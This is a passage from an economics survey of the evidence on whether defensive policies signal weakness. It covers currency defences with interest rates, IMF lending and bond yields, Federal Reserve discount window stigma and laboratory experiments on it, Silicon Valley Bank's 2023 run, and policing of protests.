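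Economists usually deal with such problems by using an instrumental variable, something that changes the policy but has no other connection with the outcome. Here, an instrument can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If agents know that the policy changed for a reason unrelated to θ, they learn nothing about θ from it, and the estimate captures only the policy's direct effect. The estimate includes the signalling effect only if agents can't tell why the policy changed.

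A direct measure of θ would help, but governments hide some of the information it requires. Chapman, Fang, Li and Stone note in *Mixed Signals* that Mexico in 1994–95, South Korea in 1997 and Russia in 1998 concealed how far their usable reserves had fallen. This supports the theory's assumption that policymakers know more than agents. Even with accurate reserve figures, a researcher would still have to guess how much each government wanted to keep its peg.

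### Interest rates and the outcome of attacks

The theory can explain in several ways why Hong Kong's defence in October 1997 lasted and Sweden's in September 1992 didn't, although both raised overnight interest rates to similar levels. Hong Kong may have been stronger, traders may have believed that it was, or traders in the two markets may have expected different things of each other. Neither government acted before the pressure began. *A Simple Test of the Effect of Interest Rate Defense* (Drazen and Hubrich, 2006) finds the first signs of Europe's currency crisis in Swedish interest rates in December 1991, nine months before the September 1992 increase.

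Larger samples don't settle the matter either. Kraay (2003), in *Do high interest rates defend currencies during speculative attacks?*, found that high rates neither protect a currency nor make a devaluation more likely. Drazen reports that an earlier version covered more than 300 successful and failed attacks in rich and poor countries. Heavy selling can lead a central bank to raise rates and also bring down the peg, so a simple comparison would make high rates look harmful. Kraay used instrumental variables to correct for this and still found no systematic link between interest rates and outcomes.

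One would expect his result if traders ignored interest rates, as they do in the inactive-policy equilibrium, or if a rate rise reassured traders in some crises and alarmed them in others, as in Drazen's theory. The sample consists of attacks, so it leaves out any rate rise that prevented one.

Two other studies suggest that averaging over very different countries hides real effects. Hubrich used a large sample similar to Kraay's and did find significant effects of monetary policy. He also found that countries with high inflation are more likely both to raise rates when attacked and to lose their pegs. A study that ignores inflation could therefore link high rates with failure even if raising them helps each country defend its peg.

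Goderis and Ioannidou replied to Kraay in a 2008 paper with the same main title, *Do high interest rates defend currencies during speculative attacks?* They found that high rates make a successful attack less likely in countries where companies have little short-term debt. Companies that must soon renew their loans suffer most from high rates, so in countries with many of them a rate rise may weaken the economy the central bank is trying to protect. That would lower θ itself, which can't happen in the basic model.

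### What forecasters expected after a rate rise

Drazen and Hubrich studied what professional forecasters expected, so they did not have to classify attacks as successes or failures. They used monthly forecasts of eight European currencies against the German mark, mostly for 1989 to 1994. The forecasters worked for commercial banks and other multinational companies and predicted exchange rates 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead.

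The test relies on interest parity. If a Danish loan pays 3% a year more than a German one, the krone's expected fall and the extra return investors want for risk must add up to 3%. Drazen and Hubrich knew the interest rates and the exchange-rate forecasts, so they could calculate this risk premium as the remainder. They then split the exchange rate expected next month into three parts: the forecast for a year ahead, the interest rates expected in the meantime and the risk premium over the same period.

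For each part, they estimated the effect of a rise in the overnight interest rate relative to Germany's. They also pooled the countries into a calm period, up to November 1991, and a crisis period after it. A rise of one percentage point above the average changed next month's expected exchange rate as follows:

| Effect through | Calm period | Crisis period |
|---|---|---|
| Expected interest rates | 0.81% stronger | 0.52% stronger |
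| Risk premium | 0.84% weaker | 0.40% weaker |
| Forecast for a year ahead | 0.04% stronger (not significant) | 0.19% weaker |
| All three | 0.01% stronger (not significant) | Less than 0.1% weaker |

The first row suggests that forecasters and markets took an overnight rise as a sign that rates would stay high for months, which fits a government signalling its commitment to the peg. But in the crisis period, the year-ahead forecast got worse. Drazen and Hubrich see this as evidence for Drazen's theory that a rate rise can reveal both commitment and weakness. The two effects nearly cancel out, which may be why studies of only the final outcome find no effect.

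The second row is weaker evidence because the risk premium is calculated as the part of the rate gap that the forecasts don't explain. If forecasters ignored interest rates, a one-point rise in the rate gap would leave their forecasts unchanged and raise the measured premium by one point. The first two rows would then be equal and opposite, as they almost are in the calm period. The year-ahead forecast comes straight from the survey, so it doesn't have this problem.

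The link between higher overnight rates and worse forecasts has another possible explanation. Some governments didn't raise rates themselves but let them rise as traders sold the currency, so bad news could have pushed up rates and worsened the forecasts at the same time, without either causing the other. Drazen and Hubrich controlled for the current exchange rate, which should reflect some of that news, but they had no good instrumental variable and acknowledge that their estimates may be biased.

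The results also varied by country. After a rate rise, forecasters expected a stronger currency the next month in Spain and Norway and a weaker one in Belgium, France and Ireland. Rate rises had no clear effect in Denmark, Italy and Sweden. Belgium and France were the only countries where the risk premium didn't rise significantly. Drazen and Hubrich suggest that markets saw these two countries as core members of the exchange rate system, which could borrow reserves more easily, so traders had less reason to take a rate rise as a sign of low reserves. Norway's result is weak evidence on whether defence works, because its overnight rates averaged 1.9 points below Germany's.

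The calm period is closer to the theory, in which the policymaker moves before any attack. The largest interest rate rises in that period weakened the forecasts for the following months relative to the year-ahead forecast, but improved the year-ahead forecast itself. Overall, each percentage point strengthened the exchange rate expected a month ahead by 0.05%, so early rate rises don't seem to have backfired. But interest rates were also high in 1989 because several countries were still bringing inflation down, and a rate rise for that purpose isn't a defence against an expected attack.

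### IMF loans and the interest governments pay

*Mixed Signals* tries to separate the effect of the money in an IMF loan from the effect of the bad news the loan carries. It uses monthly yields on short-term government bonds from 1992 to 2002 for 66 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A yield is the return investors demand, so a higher yield means they are more worried.

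In a simple regression, announcing a new programme had no effect on yields in a country with average ties to the United States. But the IMF lends more, and imposes more conditions, in some crises than in others. Chapman and his co-authors therefore used instruments for the size of the loan and the number of conditions, including how many other countries were already in IMF programmes and how much the borrower already owed the Fund relative to its quota. The effects then came apart:

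| | Effect on the yield |
|---|---|
| Announcement of a programme | 26 percentage points higher |
| Each further 100 million SDRs lent | About 3 points lower |
| Each further type of condition | 1 point lower |

By these estimates, a loan with the typical six or so conditions had to exceed roughly 650 million SDRs (special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account) before the money and the conditions outweighed the bad news. In a version that compares each country only with itself at other times, the threshold is about 1.1 billion. Zwart's theory also implies that a small loan can do harm when a large one would help.

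A loan 1.4 billion SDRs larger is estimated to lower bond yields by 44 percentage points, an effect so large that a few countries with extremely high yields may account for it. The bonds were also in the countries' own currencies, so their yields rise with expected inflation as well as default risk.

A more basic limitation is that the instruments apply to the terms of the loan but not to the decision to borrow. Governments turn to the IMF when their finances are getting worse, so yields would probably have risen in those months anyway. The 26 points therefore reflect both what investors learned from the announcement and what they already knew about the crisis.

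Countries with closer ties to the United States got larger IMF loans with fewer conditions. In July 1998, for example, the IMF committed 6.3 billion SDRs to Russia, and Chapman and his co-authors estimate that 1.65 billion of this was due to American banks' exposure there. Yet loan announcements raised these countries' bond yields by more, which Chapman and his co-authors attribute to investors expecting the IMF to be lenient when such countries break their promises.

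Gehring and Lang reach a more favourable conclusion in *Stigma or Cushion?*, using credit ratings and investor assessments for 100 countries from 1987 to 2013. They find that IMF programmes cushioned countries against falling creditworthiness, even though the policies the programmes required tended to shrink the economy. They try to isolate the programmes' effect in two main ways, and both give this result. The first uses changes in how much money the IMF has available, which affect lending to some countries more than others and don't depend on how any one borrower is doing that year. The second compares a country's creditworthiness just before and after events in its programme, while allowing for the average effect of everything else that happened to it that year.

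They also read the statements that rating agencies published with their decisions and found that the agencies viewed IMF programmes positively, especially when governments had committed to reforms. This suggests why lending can be good news even if it reveals weakness. The agencies were judging what the country would do next as well as its current strength, whereas in the models where a loan is bad news, θ is fixed before the lender acts.

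These findings don't rule out a harmful signal. In theory, a loan is bad news because the countries that get loans are weak ones, so a method that removes the difference between borrowers and non-borrowers may also remove some of the signal. If investors know that the IMF is lending more because it has more money, they learn less about the borrower from a loan. This is less of a problem for the event study, because investors still see an ordinary programme.

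Chahine, Panizza and Suedekum, in *IMF programs and borrowing costs does size matter?*, compare bonds that governments sold in the six months before a programme began with bonds they sold in the six months after. Their sample has 408 bonds from 23 countries and 68 programmes between 2001 and 2022. Approval of a programme lowered the interest rate on new bonds by 72 basis points (0.72 percentage points) on average. In countries already in or near a crisis, each additional 1% of GDP in lending lowered it by a further 100 basis points. Unadjusted average rates were slightly higher after approval, at 5.18% compared with 4.92%, so the finding depends on the adjustments in the regression.

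Because the method needs bonds from both periods, it excludes 95 of the 163 programmes in those years. In 75 of these, the country sold no international bonds in either period, and in another 11 it sold bonds before the programme but none in the six months after. Any loan that frightened investors so badly that the government could no longer borrow would be among those 11. Chahine and colleagues say their results apply only to countries that kept access to the market. For those countries, approval seems to have been good news, or at least to have brought enough money to outweigh any bad news.

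### Banks that avoid the central bank's help

In emergency borrowing, the defender is a bank rather than a policymaker. The bank knows more than its depositors and investors about how large a run it could survive. Borrowing cash lets it pay out more withdrawals but doesn't raise the cost of withdrawing. The bank would prefer that nobody noticed the borrowing, whereas the policymaker in the basic game needs agents to see her measure.

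The US Federal Reserve lends to sound banks through its discount window. Banks have long been reluctant to use it because they fear that others will take borrowing as a sign of weakness, a problem known as stigma. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) found in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* that banks were willing to pay at least 44 basis points more on average to avoid the window, and 143 more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

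*Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) looked for stigma between April 2014 and July 2024. It counted the loans in the federal funds market, where banks lend to each other overnight, on which a bank paid more than the discount window would have charged. The number of banks borrowing from the window would be a poor measure, because a bank that stays away may not need the money. The paper's count understates stigma, since it misses banks that are afraid of the window but find a cheaper loan elsewhere.

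Discount window stigma rose sharply during a disruption in short-term lending markets in September 2019 and again at the start of the pandemic, and faded quickly both times. It also appeared eight months before the bank failures of March 2023 and was still present a year after them. In the year after First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, small American banks borrowed more than half of their federal funds at rates above the discount window rate, paying 13 basis points more on average.

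Hal Scott, a specialist in financial regulation, objects that banks may pay more than the window rate for other reasons, most notably that they must pledge collateral to borrow at the window but not to borrow federal funds. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar answer that banks lose little by pledging it, because two-thirds of the collateral at the window consists of assets that private lenders usually won't accept, such as consumer and commercial loans. In March 2023, a bank that paid more than the window rate could also have borrowed three-quarters of that money at the window, on average, against collateral it had already pledged there.

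The study also tested whether borrowing at the window is a sign of weakness. Banks that borrowed there were less likely to fail than a typical bank, while those that paid extra to avoid it were more than three times as likely to fail. This doesn't show that the window makes banks safer, because the Fed's main lending programme is open only to sound banks, and weak banks may stay away to protect their reputations. But investors who treated borrowing as bad news would have been wrong on average. The window resembles the lender in Brandes and Schüle's model, whose support is good news because it refuses hopeless cases, but banks behave as if investors saw borrowing as bad news.

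In March 2020, the eight largest American banks, which were among the strongest, announced that they had borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, with the stated aim of removing the stigma of using it. If strong banks borrow as often as weak ones, nobody can infer weakness from borrowing. The eight banks accounted for about 21% of the money outstanding at the window that month, but their share fell to 5% over the next two years and was zero from July 2022. Strong banks have little need for the money, so it is hard for them to keep borrowing just to protect the reputation of others.

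### Stigma in the laboratory

Experiments can solve some of these problems because the researcher knows how strong each bank is. In *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt (2024) paid subjects to act as banks and investors. Each bank privately learns whether it is solvent and whether it needs cash. If it needs cash, it can borrow cheaply at the discount window or pay more elsewhere. An investor, who may detect borrowing at the window but not elsewhere, then decides whether to fund the bank.

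Detection is less likely when many banks borrow at the window, and this can produce two equilibria. For example, if the window saves a bank 20 and losing its investor costs it 100, the bank uses the window only if the chance of detection is below 20%. In one equilibrium, all the banks that need cash use the window, which makes each harder to detect, while in the other none do, because a bank that borrowed alone would be easy to spot. Investors refuse to fund a detected bank in both equilibria, since banks that need cash are more likely to be insolvent. As in the regime-change game, expectations decide the outcome, but here the defenders have to coordinate, not the attackers.

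An earlier experiment by Armantier and Holt, *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma* (2020), found that forcing banks to borrow at random times prevented stigma, while making the window cheaper or borrowing harder to detect did not. If no bank borrowed voluntarily, the only banks at the window would be those chosen at random, so detecting one would reveal nothing about its finances, just as a policy fixed in advance reveals nothing about θ. Investors would then fund that bank, and banks that needed cash could use the window safely, so the stigma equilibrium disappears.

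The 2024 experiments tested whether such measures also work once stigma exists. Each had six sessions, with six banks and six investors in each. For 15 rounds, the subjects played under rules that had produced strong stigma before. For the next 15, Armantier and Holt introduced one of three remedies, each of which left only the equilibrium without stigma:

| Remedy | Banks borrowing at the window in the last three rounds |
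|---|---|
| Forced borrowing at random times | At most 50% |
| Forced borrowing twice as often | Higher, but stigma remained |
| Borrowing at the window is free | Below 70% |

In the earlier experiment, more than 75% of banks used the discount window when forced borrowing was in place from the first round. With free borrowing, using the window was the best choice whatever the other players did, but about a third of banks still avoided it. In a later version of the paper, Armantier and Holt attribute this to inertia and report that opening a new facility alongside the old one can help, since the new one has no history of banks avoiding it.

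In the theory, players adjust at once when a rule change removes an equilibrium, but in the laboratory many kept behaving as before. This matters for policy traps because a policymaker who has intervened without success may find that agents keep disregarding her even after she makes a change that should win them over. The laboratory stakes were small, with average earnings of about $26, but the Fed's own attempts to remove the stigma of borrowing from it, including a reform in 2003 and cheaper loans in 2007 and 2020, haven't had lasting success either.

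### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, announced that it had sold securities at a loss and planned to raise new capital. The next day, depositors withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar compare this with the run on Washington Mutual in 2008, when depositors took 16 days to withdraw $19 billion, or 10% of deposits.

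This looks like a clear case of a preemptive defence that provoked an attack. Selling the securities raised cash, and new capital from investors would have made the bank stronger, but the announcement drew depositors' attention to its losses before it had raised that capital. Unlike the policymaker in the basic model, the bank presumably didn't foresee the reaction.

The case can't show how much of the run the announcement caused, because the losses were real and depositors might have discovered them anyway. The bank also had few alternatives. According to Armantier and Holt, it had pledged little collateral at the discount window and hadn't tested its ability to borrow there for more than a year. Signature Bank, which failed the same month, had pledged none and hadn't run a test in more than five years. Stigma may have contributed to this lack of preparation, but an unprepared bank can't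 borrow quickly even if it doesn't fear being seen to borrow.

### Police and protest

Lukyanov cites Lorentzen's *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) to support the idea that security measures can reveal a government's vulnerability, but the paper is about why an authoritarian government might allow protests. Lorentzen argues that China's central government tolerates small protests over economic grievances because they help it find out which groups are discontented and how local officials are behaving. In this argument the government learns from the protesters, so the paper is not evidence for Lukyanov's example, in which a heavy police presence encourages protest by making the government look afraid.

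Testing that idea directly would require comparing police deployments of similar size, some ordered because the government expects unrest and others for an unrelated reason, such as a state visit arranged months earlier. Both kinds make protesting equally risky, but people can learn about the government's worries only from the first. If protesters see the first kind as a sign of weakness, they should turn out in larger numbers than when the police are there for a visit. The researcher would still have to allow for the unrest that the government expected, which would bring out more protesters whatever they thought of the police.
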